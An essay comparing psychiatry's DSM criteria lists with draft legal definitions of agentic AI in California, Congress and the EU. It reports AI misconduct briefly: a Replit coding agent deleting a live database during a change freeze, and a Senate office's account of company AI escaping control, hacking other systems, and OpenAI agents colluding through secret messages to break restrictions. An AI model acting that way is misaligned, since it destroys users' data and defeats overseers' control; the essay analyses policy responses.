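# Defining Agentic AI by Lists of Criteria: Lessons from Psychiatric Diagnosis

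## What a cluster-style definition is and why psychiatry adopted it

Agentic AI is artificial intelligence that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools or accounts with limited human direction. Lawmakers have started to impose duties, and sometimes bans, on it, so an assessor has to decide whether a given system counts. The assessor may be a regulator, an auditor, or a developer reading the statute before a launch. To decide, the assessor can use a list of features, called criteria, and mark each one as present or absent. A cluster-style definition requires enough of the criteria to be present, but not all of them. The American Psychiatric Association has used such definitions since 1980 in its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), and researchers have spent decades measuring how well they work.

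A plain chatbot takes a question and returns text, such as a draft letter to a landlord. An AI agent is built around the same kind of language model but can also act, for example by sending the letter. In *Agentic AI* (2026), Darous, an engineer at the French data protection authority, breaks the process into steps: the model receives a request, works out a plan, calls a tool such as an email account or a code editor, observes the result and decides what to do next.

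Products cross that line gradually. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it only generated text. OpenAI added web browsing in March 2023, memory in February 2024 and, in June 2025, a standard connection that lets the model operate many other companies' applications. To say when ChatGPT became an agent, one must first choose which of those features matter, and people choose differently. Darous found no universally accepted definition and cites a February 2026 OECD report that collected about ten.

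### Three ways to count

A definition of agentic AI might list three criteria: the system acts through external tools, plans several steps ahead, and runs without a person approving each action. A drafter can combine them in three ways.

- Under an **all-of rule**, a system meets the definition only when every criterion is present. A planner that uses tools but waits for approval before each action falls outside.
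- Under an **any-of rule**, one criterion is enough. A simple chatbot that searches the web when its user clicks "allow" falls inside, because a search engine is an external tool.
- Under a **polythetic** (or some-of) **rule**, a system needs at least *k* of the *n* criteria. If *k* is two, the planner comes in and the chatbot stays out.

A drafter can set *k* anywhere from one, which gives the any-of rule, to *n*, which gives the all-of rule. The drafter can also add a required core, meaning one or more criteria that must be present regardless of which others are met.

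### Where the polythetic idea came from

*Artefacts and Family Resemblance* notes that writers usually trace the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on the word "game". Wittgenstein asked readers to look at games rather than assume that they all have something in common. Board games share features with card games, and card games with ball games, but some features are lost from one kind to the next. A child throwing a ball at a wall, for example, has no opponent and cannot win. Games resemble one another as members of a family do, without a single trait that they all share.

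That describes how people use a word but gives an assessor no procedure for deciding a doubtful case. The philosopher Morton Beckner came closer to such a procedure in *The Biological Way of Thought* (1959). *Monothetic / polythetic classification* (Hjørland, 2006) reproduces the passage. Beckner wrote that an ordinary class is defined by properties that are necessary and sufficient for membership. But a group can also be defined by a set of properties such that each individual has a large, unspecified number of them, each property occurs in a large number of the individuals, and no property occurs in all of them. The information scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen later gave a small example with four individuals. The first has properties A, B and C, the second A, B and D, the third A, C and D, and the fourth B, C and D. Any two of them share two properties, but no property belongs to all four.

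Beckner called such a group "polytypic". Biologists already used that word for a species with several subspecies, so the microbiologist Peter Sneath proposed "polythetic" instead, and he and Robert Sokal spread the term in *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963). They wanted to group organisms in a way that did not depend on a taxonomist's taste. *Categorizing Ideas about Trees* explains that they converted organisms' characters into a table of distances between pairs and grouped the organisms by overall similarity. They did not claim that the groups reflected ancestry. Psychiatrists mostly did not know what caused the conditions they treated, so they too had reason to want a way to sort cases by similarity without a theory of origins.

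According to Hjørland's summary, J. P. Sutcliffe argued in the 1990s that a "class" whose members have no property in common is not a class at all, and that polythetic classification is therefore incoherent. This objection seems right about loose family resemblance but much less damaging to a rule that specifies how many criteria must be met. Beckner left that number unspecified. Once a drafter fixes it, every member shares the property of having at least *k* of the *n* criteria, and an assessor can check for it. The practical worry remains that this shared property may not be informative enough to be useful.

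### Psychiatry before explicit criteria

The first two editions of the DSM, from 1952 and 1968, contained no criteria. *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders* describes their format as brief paragraphs of general description, which clinicians compared with their patients. Clinicians found this easy, but they often disagreed. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck, Ward and colleagues, 1962), pairs of psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients and agreed on the specific diagnosis 54% of the time, a higher rate than in comparable studies. When both psychiatrists said they were certain, agreement rose to 81%.

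Raw percentages overstate how well assessors agree, because two people guessing will sometimes match. In *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, Spitzer and Fleiss (1974) therefore re-examined the published studies using kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) report the resulting values as 0.57 for schizophrenia, 0.45 for anxiety and 0.41 for affective disorders (depression and mania). Spitzer and Fleiss considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory.

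The disagreement also distorted national statistics. *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry* (Little, 1969) cites first-admission rates for schizophrenia about 50% higher in the United States than in England and Wales, while first admissions for manic-depressive psychosis were nine times as high in England and Wales. If real, these gaps would have been a major clue to the causes of both illnesses. *Cross-national study of diagnosis of mental disorders* (Gurland, Fleiss and colleagues, 1970) examined samples of patients from public mental hospitals in New York and London and found that most of the difference came from how staff diagnosed them. Leaving aside addiction and organic disease, New York doctors tended to diagnose schizophrenia in all kinds of patients, whereas London doctors divided them between schizophrenia and affective disorder. However, Cooper and colleagues (1969)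 compared admissions to an American and an English hospital and found genuine clinical differences as well as differences in labelling.

Little also reports evidence that a shared definition may not settle such disputes. Hordern and colleagues (1968) found that British and American psychiatrists ranked the signs of schizophrenia in much the same order of importance. They still disagreed about particular patients, because each group noticed some signs and overlooked others.

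### From St. Louis to DSM-III

Few American psychiatrists then worried about this. Psychoanalysts ran nearly every department, and they generally thought that diagnosis did patients little good. Washington University in St. Louis was the main exception. In 1967 a trainee there, John Feighner, proposed reviewing the papers that gave psychiatric diagnosis its scientific basis. Senior colleagues, including Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, decided that the existing concepts were too vague to review and began rewriting them. The group met for about nine months, settled each point by consensus, and in 1972 published explicit criteria for 14 disorders, known as the Feighner criteria.

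The list for depression was adapted from criteria that Walter Cassidy and colleagues used in 1957. They diagnosed the illness in patients who reported a change of mood and had any six of ten other symptoms. When a researcher telephoned in 1980 to ask why six, Cassidy replied, "It sounded about right." The St. Louis group added guilt to the list, dropped constipation because most constipated people are not depressed, and required five of eight symptoms. They had no study comparing five with four or six, but they did have evidence for a decision about the alcoholism criteria. They left out questions about how much and how often a person drank because the answers were hard to verify and a review of 96 diagnosed cases showed that omitting them changed no diagnosis.

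Some lists included criteria that every patient had to meet. *How "mood-incongruent psychosis" was included under affective disorders in the DSM-III* recounts that a diagnosis of schizophrenia required both at least six months of illness without a return to the patient's earlier level of functioning and no episode of depression or mania that would qualify as a disorder in its own right. Guze later explained that polythetic lists, which require only some of the listed symptoms, suited psychiatry because mental disorders rarely have one telltale sign. Patients with the same disorder share a good proportion of their symptoms, but no particular symptom is common to all of them.

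Robert Spitzer, the New York psychiatrist who had written the 1974 review with Fleiss, needed common criteria for a study of depression at several hospitals. With Jean Endicott and Robins, he revised and extended the St. Louis lists into the Research Diagnostic Criteria, which the three circulated in 1975 and published as a journal article in 1978. Spitzer (1989) recalled in *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry* that assessors using these criteria agreed considerably better than in earlier studies. By 1978, Spitzer was also in charge of the next DSM. He and his colleagues argued that it should include criteria because clinicians' differing rules for including and excluding cases were the largest single source of disagreement. That argument fits poorly with Hordern's result, in which the rules were similar and the diagnoses still diverged.

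Legal and financial pressures also encouraged psychiatry to define its disorders more precisely. *Social inequality, scientific inequality, and the future of mental illness* reports that a 1962 amendment to American drug law tied prescription drugs to specific diseases, at a time when psychiatry's diseases had no clear boundaries. In the 1970s, government and insurers cut their support, partly because, according to *A brief historicity of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, they thought psychiatry's loose classification contributed to weak research and needless spending. DSM-III, published in 1980, gave criteria for virtually all of its more than 200 disorders. Only one task force member dissented, wanting to reserve such criteria for research, but the majority made them the basis of everyday diagnosis as well.

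### The rule for major depression

The best-known rule of this kind is the one for a major depressive episode. The nine symptoms, which *Evaluation of major depression in a routine clinical assessment* lists from the fourth edition and which the current DSM-5 keeps, are:

1. depressed mood most of the day
2. markedly reduced interest or pleasure in almost all activities
3. significant change in weight or appetite
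4. insomnia, or sleeping too much
5. physical agitation or slowing
6. fatigue or loss of energy
7. feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
8. poor concentration or indecision
9. recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

At least five symptoms must be present nearly every day during the same two weeks, and at least one must be depressed mood or loss of interest. Someone with low mood, insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration has four symptoms and does not qualify, but would qualify with marked weight loss as well. A patient with insomnia, fatigue, weight loss, agitation and poor concentration has five symptoms but does not qualify, however severe they are, because none of them is depressed mood or loss of interest.

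This definition contains all three kinds of rule, though people often cite it as a simple polythetic one. Several of the nine items are themselves any-of rules. *A population-based twin study of the symptomatic diagnostic criteria for major depression* merged 14 separate symptoms into the official nine, so a patient who barely sleeps and a patient who sleeps all day meet the same criterion. The required core is an any-of rule over two symptoms. The definition as a whole is an all-of rule, because besides meeting the symptom count, the episode must cause significant distress or impairment and must not be the direct effect of a drug or a medical condition. Two patients can meet all these requirements and have only one symptom in common.

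The rule is intricate enough that even specialists misread it. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (Montero-Espinoza, 2025), for example, says that both core symptoms are required, when the manual requires only one. The threshold of five symptoms out of nine is also a convention. The World Health Organization's current classification, ICD-11, requires five of ten, including at least one of the two in an "affective" group, according to *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*.

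The rule also depends on having people who can apply it. *Factors associated with postpartum depression among women in Vientiane Capital* reports that Laos had no doctors able to diagnose depression by the DSM-5 criteria, which require five of nine symptoms, including a core symptom. The study instead used two questions, one about two weeks of distress or unhappiness and one about thoughts of self-harm or suicide, and counted a yes to either as depression. A regulator with too few engineers could similarly simplify a careful definition of agentic AI.

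### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which assessors working separately reach the same classification. Validity is the extent to which the category tracks what it is meant to track, such as a course of illness or a kind of risk. A classification can be reliable without being valid. For example, a law covering every product with "agent" in its name would produce near-perfect agreement but cover the wrong systems. Validity does require reliability, however, because a label that changes with the assessor cannot track anything consistently. Spitzer and Fleiss wrote that "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid".

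The psychiatrists who wrote DSM-III worked on diagnostic agreement first and hoped that validity would follow. They knew what evidence validity would require. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* (Surís, Holliday and North, 2016) lists the tests that Robins and Guze had proposed: a clear clinical description, exclusion of other disorders, family studies, laboratory findings, and follow-up to see whether patients with the same diagnosis have similar outcomes. Montero-Espinoza concludes that agreement did improve but that validity "remained an elusive goal". Boberg and colleagues doubt that the improvement in agreement has lasted. For a definition of agentic AI, the closest equivalent to a follow-up study would be to check whether systems that meet the definition go on to cause more of the harm the law is meant to prevent than systems that don't.

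## How laws and bills now define agentic and autonomous AI

Legislatures have defined artificial intelligence many times but have hardly ever defined agentic AI. The general definitions are too broad to help an assessor pick out agents. California's, which took effect in January 2025, covers any engineered system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and works out from its inputs what output to produce, and the European Union's AI Act uses similar words. Both a spam filter and a program that buys airline tickets meet that description. In 2026, legislators in California and in Congress tried to write narrower definitions. Their definitions counted criteria in different ways, and the consequences of meeting one ranged from an entry in a state inventory to twenty years in prison.

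### California's SB 1106

California state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1106 in February 2026. He argued that AI tools differ so much in what they can do that, without a separate definition, the legislature could over-regulate some and under-regulate others. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), a staff analysis for a July 1 hearing, sets out the bill's text, the objections to it and several rival drafts.

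The bill would have imposed very few new duties, and none on private developers. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which already analyses how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, would have had to cover agentic AI in its recommendations too. Under amendments made in July, a yearly inventory of high-risk software in state agencies would also have included agentic systems. The Department of Technology would have recorded the decisions each system could make or support, the data it used and its safeguards.

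The committee's staff still thought the wording mattered a lot, because legislators reuse definitions from earlier statutes in later ones. Eighteen months after California's definition of AI took effect, it already appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes. The staff wanted the definition simple, so that a business could tell whether a law covered it without having to answer "highly technical questions about system design". They also wanted it broad, because legislators can more easily narrow a broad term for one statute than widen a narrow one after several statutes use it.

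The June version was neither. It covered "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose output depends partly on chance, that was capable of "all of the following":

- working toward multistep or abstract objectives by breaking them into tasks or delegating them
- acting, whether by running code, using external tools, making purchases or getting into accounts that require a login
- getting outside the network or the shell (the program through which a computer takes typed commands) of the AI system or its user

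This all-of rule contains an any-of rule, since one kind of action is enough to meet the middle item. The AI also had to be stochastic, so a system had to pass four tests rather than three.

The June text used the term "agentic artificial intelligence" in its own definition, because a system could qualify "alone or in conjunction with other agentic artificial intelligence". Suppose one program can plan and act but cannot leave its network, and another can leave the network but cannot plan. Together they can do everything on the list. Each then counts as agentic AI if the other does, so an assessor could classify both as agentic, or neither, and be consistent with the text.

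The text also excluded any system that could respond only to a user's direct prompts and had no network or shell access. This exclusion was redundant because a system without such access already failed the requirement to get outside its network or shell.

#### The objections and the "or" draft

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, offered to support the bill if Cabaldon changed the definition. It made three complaints. The word "stochastic" describes today's language models but would exempt agents built in other ways, and an enforcement agency would first have to establish how stochastic a system was. Requiring a system to meet every criterion would leave out one that carries out tasks on its own and uses outside services but cannot leave its network. Some details, such as the references to purchases and logins, were already too narrow or would soon be out of date.

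On the all-of rule, CAIDP argued that experts see agentic systems as showing "one or more hallmarks of agency to varying degrees". That is close to Wittgenstein's account of games, and it is a fair reason to drop a requirement that every hallmark be present. It is a weaker reason for letting any single hallmark suffice, which is what CAIDP went on to propose. Its draft listed three alternatives joined by "or":

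- planning and carrying out tasks toward a goal with little or no human intervention
- optimising toward multistep or abstract objectives, in much the same words as the June text
- executing actions, running code or using external tools and services

However, none of these counted unless the AI had "multiple coordinated AI agents", a requirement that removes much of the breadth the "or" provides. CAIDP had objected that the June text would miss a system that executes tasks and uses outside services on its own. CAIDP's text also misses such a system if it consists of one agent. The committee's own example of harm is a coding agent made by Replit, which deleted a live database during a freeze on changes in July 2025. According to the engineer using it, the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. If that agent worked alone, it would fall outside CAIDP's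 definition.

The phrase probably comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definition of AI California had already adapted. The committee's staff quote at length from a comparison of academic definitions that the OECD published in February 2026. The comparison offers a "common understanding" of two terms that many people use interchangeably. An AI agent perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. Agentic AI "generally refers to" several coordinated agents that divide up tasks, collaborate, and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal human supervision. Under these definitions, a single AI agent does not count as agentic AI, however capable it is.

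The OECD was describing how researchers use words, not proposing a test for deciding cases, so "generally" was a sensible word to use. CAIDP turned one feature of that description into a requirement for every system. This would be an odd rule for a regulator to adopt, because a developer can often give the same job to one agent or to five, and the number of agents is a poor guide to what the system can do to a database.

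#### The staff sketch and the July text

The committee's staff started from the same OECD passage but wrote a broader definition. Their one-sentence version covers a system "composed of one or more agents" that can, at least semi-autonomously, break down tasks, adapt to changing conditions, and select, direct or execute actions toward complex objectives. A system must still meet every requirement, but the staff chose requirements that most agents meet and mentioned external tools only as an example. So requiring all the items on a list does not by itself make a definition narrow. The June text was narrow mainly because of two items on its list, those about chance and leaving the network.

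Cabaldon supplied another version, which the committee adopted and which entered the bill on July 2. Under it, a system must meet two requirements. It must be able to work toward multistep or abstract goals on its own, which means splitting up the work or handing it off, and changing course in response to results instead of waiting for the user. It must also be able to "act in the world", for which running code, using tools, making purchases and logging in to accounts are now only examples. This version drops the word "stochastic" and moves getting outside the network from the requirements to the examples. In both the committee's analysis and the amended bill, the list of examples ends with "operating outside its own", which is missing a noun. Cabaldon presumably meant "network or shell".

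The July text answers most of CAIDP's complaints without using its "or". A simple compromise would have been to keep the June list and require any two of its three capabilities. That would have covered CAIDP's example, a system that plans and acts but stays inside its network. But it would also have covered a chatbot that only searches the web, because a search both uses an external tool and takes the system outside its network. Those two criteria largely measure the same thing, so a simple system can meet both at once. The July text excludes that chatbot because it requires goal pursuit.

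The four drafts can be compared by applying them to some simple systems.

| System | June text | CAIDP draft | Staff sketch | July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that watches air fares and buys a ticket with its user's card | In | Out: only one agent | In | In |
| One coding agent that plans and tests its own work on a sealed-off machine | Out: cannot leave its network | Out: only one agent | In | In |
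| A team of planning programs that reroute delivery trucks without approval, and always give the same output for the same input | Out: not stochastic | In | In | In |
| Two linked chatbots, one of which fetches a web page on request while the other summarises it | Out: no multistep goal | In, if each chatbot counts as an agent | Out | Out |

The June text and CAIDP's draft match only on the coding agent, which both exclude. The staff sketch and the July text match on all four cases, even though they divide up the criteria differently. Four cases cannot show that the two are equivalent, but they do suggest that the content of the criteria affected the results more than the choice between "and" and "or" did.

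#### What happened to the bill

SB 1106 passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly privacy committee 12–0, with no registered opposition. GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, shows that the Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, where it places bills that would cost the state money, on August 5. On August 13 the committee held it "in committee and under submission". Two days later GovBuddy still accurately listed the bill as having passed its first house, but a bill that Appropriations holds in the last weeks of a two-year session does not normally come back. The committee uses the suspense file to weigh costs, so the hold is only weak evidence about what legislators thought of the definition.

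CAIDP had pointed out that SB 1106 would have been the first U.S. state or federal law to define agentic AI. Because the bill failed, no assessor has ever had to apply its July text, though other drafters can still use it as a model.

### A ban that one trait can trigger

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on September 23, 2026. The bill uses a far looser rule, with a far heavier consequence. It does not use the term "agentic AI", but several of its criteria concern what a system can do without human control. It has three definitions, each with a different consequence.

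The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system meets the bill's definition if it can beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it is able to devise and execute a scheme to wipe people out or leave them powerless. For "advanced" AI, the bill proposes a pause instead of a permanent ban. That category has a single criterion, which is that developers used at least 10^25 computing operations to train the system. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

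The third definition is the one that most resembles a diagnostic list. Del Schlangen, who criticised the bill in the magazine Reason in November 2026, explains that it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and names six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The list includes:

- the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
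- the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the ability to give people "uplift", or added help, in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to deceive humans
- the ability to modify its own functions

The last three come from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). When the sponsors announced the bill, they also named "subverting shutdown commands" among the dangerous abilities they wanted to ban. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign, but Roll Call and Schlangen both report that the bill prohibits systems with these traits.

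#### Why the sponsors want it

On September 3, Bernie Sanders's Senate office set out the case for a ban, based mostly on recent events, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. At OpenAI, more than 1,000 agents had found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Researchers had used AI to create new viruses, which the sponsors took as a sign that others could use it to make bioweapons. The companies had promised to stop development if their technology outran their safeguards, but in the sponsors' view none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

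Casar told reporters that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who support a ban.

Given these fears, an any-of rule makes sense. A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence might come too late, because by then the system might be able to resist it. The sponsors therefore applied the ban to abilities that could lead to superintelligence. If a single ability, such as designing a pathogen, could kill millions of people, it would be perverse to wait for a second one before acting.

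#### Whether systems in use already qualify

Schlangen objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies run today. He cites the sponsors' press release, which said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both are traits listed in the bill, and either would be enough. He also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but the bill's wording is "automate or greatly accelerate", so a system that automates research would meet the criterion regardless of how much it speeds up the work.

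This seems to be a correct reading of the text, but whether it counts against the bill depends on what one thinks the bill is for. Sanders and Casar could answer that they mean to cover today's most powerful models, because those models were behind the incidents they cite. Their plan also has the new department supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", so a developer might be able to make a banned model lawful by removing the dangerous capability.

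That answer fits the pause better than the list of traits. The pause covers only very large models, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. The trait ban applies to any system with a listed trait and covers possession as well as development. Someone who keeps a copy of a freely downloadable model that is good at hacking would apparently possess a banned system. If the bill's wording on deception is as broad as Roll Call's paraphrase, it could even cover a poker program, which has to bluff to play well. According to Schlangen, the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so the owner of such a program could not safely ignore whether it is banned. A company could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", and prison terms run up to 20 years.

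Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* shows how an any-of rule can cancel careful drafting elsewhere in a bill. In a summary from before the bill's introduction, superintelligence covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, which a good language model arguably already does. The introduced bill, as Stan reports it, requires a system to beat humans in most domains or tasks, a much harder test. But the change protects few developers, because a system that fails this test is still illegal if it has even one precursor trait. The easiest trait to meet therefore decides how far the ban extends. Under an all-of rule, the hardest criterion sets the limit, as the network requirement did in California's June text.

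Casar has since called for a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on November 11, he said he thought it might win some Republican votes. A bill with one criterion would remove the counting problem, but its coverage would depend entirely on how that criterion is worded. Schlangen notes that "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the existing bill, without a definition. Cappelletti thought the existing bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

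An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, would make developers submit their systems to testing. The Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025 as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It directs the Secretary of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. According to *S. 2938*, a summary on the bill-tracking site Legisletter, developers who did not comply could not deploy a covered system and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill has two cosponsors, one from each party, and went to the Senate Commerce Committee. An over-broad definition would do less damage here than in the Sanders and Casar bill, since a harmless system would have to be evaluated but would not be illegal to own.

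### A list with no counting rule

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not define agentic AI. Annex XIII mentions autonomy and tool use, but as factors for an official to consider rather than criteria to count.

The annex concerns general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, that pose "systemic risk". A model can enter that category in two main ways. If its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, the Act presumes that it belongs. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below that figure, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. In making that judgement it must take seven things into account:

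1. the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training
2. the quality or size of the training data
3. the amount of computing used in training
4. the kinds of input and output the model handles
5. its results on benchmarks and evaluations, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to
6. its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
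7. the number of registered end users

The annex sets no minimum number of factors and gives them no weights. Most of them cannot be present or absent, since every model has some number of parameters and some amount of training data. The Commission could designate a model that uses no tools, or decline to designate a highly autonomous one. Autonomy and tools share one entry with several other capabilities, while five of the seven entries are about size or reach. So a developer cannot tell from the annex alone whether giving its model more autonomy would change its legal position.

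This resembles the DSM before 1980, when clinicians matched patients to general descriptions and often disagreed. The EU limits that problem by letting only the Commission designate models, so two assessors cannot reach opposite official answers about the same one. The Commission could still treat similar models differently over time, or developers could be unable to predict its decisions. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation. The Commission can also revise the factors without a new law, which may be useful because the field changes quickly enough that CAIDP expected parts of California's list to go out of date soon.

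The annex also differs from the California drafts because it classifies models, whereas SB 1106 was about systems. The same model can answer questions in a chatbot and run a company's purchasing as an agent, depending on which tools someone connects to it. The developer of a designated model must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. But because the designation applies to the model, it does not separate the chatbot from the purchasing agent, the distinction Cabaldon was trying to draw.

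None of these texts uses a true some-of rule like the DSM's. The July version of SB 1106 comes closest, because it requires a system to pursue goals and accepts any of several ways of acting. Each of the others requires every item on its list, accepts any one item, or lets an official weigh the items.

| Definition | Rule | Legal consequence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI, SB 1106, June text | All of three capabilities, and the AI must be stochastic | Coverage in a state risk analysis | Replaced in July |
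| Agentic AI, CAIDP draft | Any of three, with multiple coordinated agents as a required core | Same as SB 1106 | Not adopted |
| Agentic AI, committee staff sketch | All of three broad abilities, in one or more agents | Same as SB 1106 | Not adopted |
| Agentic AI, SB 1106, July text | Goal pursuit and acting in the world, with any kind of action enough | State risk analysis and inventory of agencies' systems | Held in committee on August 13 |
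| Agentic AI, OECD common understanding | None: a description of typical features | None | Published in February |
| Superintelligence, S. 5493 | Either of two | Permanent ban, with prison terms of up to 20 years | Introduced in September |
| Precursor characteristic, S. 5493 | Any of six | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying the system | Introduced in September |
| Advanced AI, S. 5493 | One number: 10^25 training operations or more | Pause, then a federal charter | Introduced in September |
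| Systemic-risk model, EU AI Act, compute presumption | One number: more than 10^25 training operations, open to rebuttal | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security duties | In force |
| Systemic-risk model, EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Seven factors, with no count or weights | Same duties, once the Commission designates the model | In force |

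## Deciding what the definition is for, and how far psychiatry is a guide

Whether a list of criteria is good depends on what the law is for. The June text of SB 1106, for example, left out a coding agent that runs on a sealed-off machine. That gap would do little harm in a law about attacks on the power grid, which such an agent cannot reach, but it would be serious in a law about software that destroys its owner's data.

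In psychiatry, too, the usefulness of a diagnosis depends on who uses it and why. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, separate a diagnosis's validity from its utility, which is roughly the information it gives about a patient's prospects and likely response to treatment. The concept of schizophrenia may be invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer. Different definitions of the same illness can also suit different purposes. The DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia is good at predicting patients' outcomes, while a much broader "schizophrenia spectrum" is more useful to geneticists because it picks out a highly heritable condition.

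### Umbrella terms and triggers

A legal definition can be an umbrella term, which legislators reuse in many statutes with different aims, or a trigger, which determines who owes one duty. The California committee's staff treated SB 1106 mainly as an umbrella term. The list of precursor traits in the Sanders and Casar bill is a trigger for a ban.

Congress wrote an umbrella definition of AI into the defense authorization act of 2018. In their handbook on legal definitions of AI, *Defining Technologies of our Time*, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) explain that the Department of Defense needed a common vocabulary for planning and budgeting. A broad definition suited that purpose, and this one has five alternative descriptions, one of which covers any "set of techniques, including machine learning" that approximates a cognitive task. Its opening words, "In this section", limit it to one section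 of the act, but later legislators have borrowed it by reference more often than any other definition of AI.

A broad legal definition often comes with other terms, such as "high-risk system" or "consequential decision", that limit who owes a duty. A drafter who borrows the definition without those terms produces a law that applies much more broadly than the original. Federal agencies used to be able to fix some of these problems, because courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, so Adams and colleagues think Congress now has to get its definitions right in the statute itself.

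The California staff argued that legislators can easily narrow a broad umbrella definition later. They can, but they might forget to. It would be safer if the definition imposed no duty by itself and each later statute added the criterion required for its own duty. For example, a law on payments could cover agentic AI "that can spend money without a person's approval".

When a definition triggers a duty, the drafter can consider the consequences of wrongly including a system that does not need the duty and of wrongly excluding one that does.

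| Consequence of meeting the definition | Cost of a wrong inclusion | Cost of a wrong exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in an inventory | Paperwork, and a longer list that is harder to use | Officials may not know the system exists until it fails |
| Incident reporting | Staff time, and trivial reports that bury serious ones | Other users get no warning of a fault |
| Licensing | Delay and legal fees, which may stop a small developer | A dangerous system goes on sale without a review |
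| Ban | People lose a useful system, and its owner may face prison | The disaster that the ban was supposed to prevent |

An inventory can use a broad definition because an official can delete a mistaken entry. A definition for a ban is harder to write because wrongly including a system and wrongly leaving one out are both serious mistakes. Sanders and Casar worry about the right-hand column and Schlangen about the middle one, and both concerns are reasonable. To address both, a drafter might use a broad definition to trigger testing and a narrow one to trigger the ban.

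The psychiatrists who revised the DSM faced the same choice whenever a diagnosis had legal effects. Paul Appelbaum, who advised on those effects for DSM-5, describes several cases in *DSM-5 and Forensic Psychiatry* (2014). One was a proposal to add "hypersexual disorder", which an early draft defined by three or more of five criteria. Reviewers doubted that the list could separate a disorder from normal behaviour, particularly in adolescents. They also expected people charged with sex-related offences to use the diagnosis as an excuse, and the proposal failed.

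The proposal to merge several autism diagnoses into one raised the opposite fear: parents worried that their children would no longer qualify and would lose publicly funded services. Researchers then applied the new criteria to children who already had one of the affected diagnoses, the pervasive developmental disorders, and found that 91% still qualified. This helped the merger go through. A legislature could run the same check before amending a definition of agentic AI, by applying the old and new texts to known systems and seeing which ones are classified differently.

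Appelbaum adds that reviewers wanted stronger evidence for changes likely to have a large legal impact. Legislatures could sensibly adopt that rule too. Informed judgement is enough support for a criterion that leads to an inventory entry, but not for one that can send someone to prison.

### What happened when courts used the DSM

DSM-III warned in 1980 that its use outside the clinic, in deciding legal responsibility or insurance payments, "must be critically examined in each instance" (quoted in Andreasen, 2006, *DSM and the Death of Phenomenology in America*). Later editions carried warnings too. *DSM and ICD classifications in medico-legal reporting* cites DSM-5's warning that courts may misuse or misunderstand diagnostic information, and describes expert witnesses doing so.

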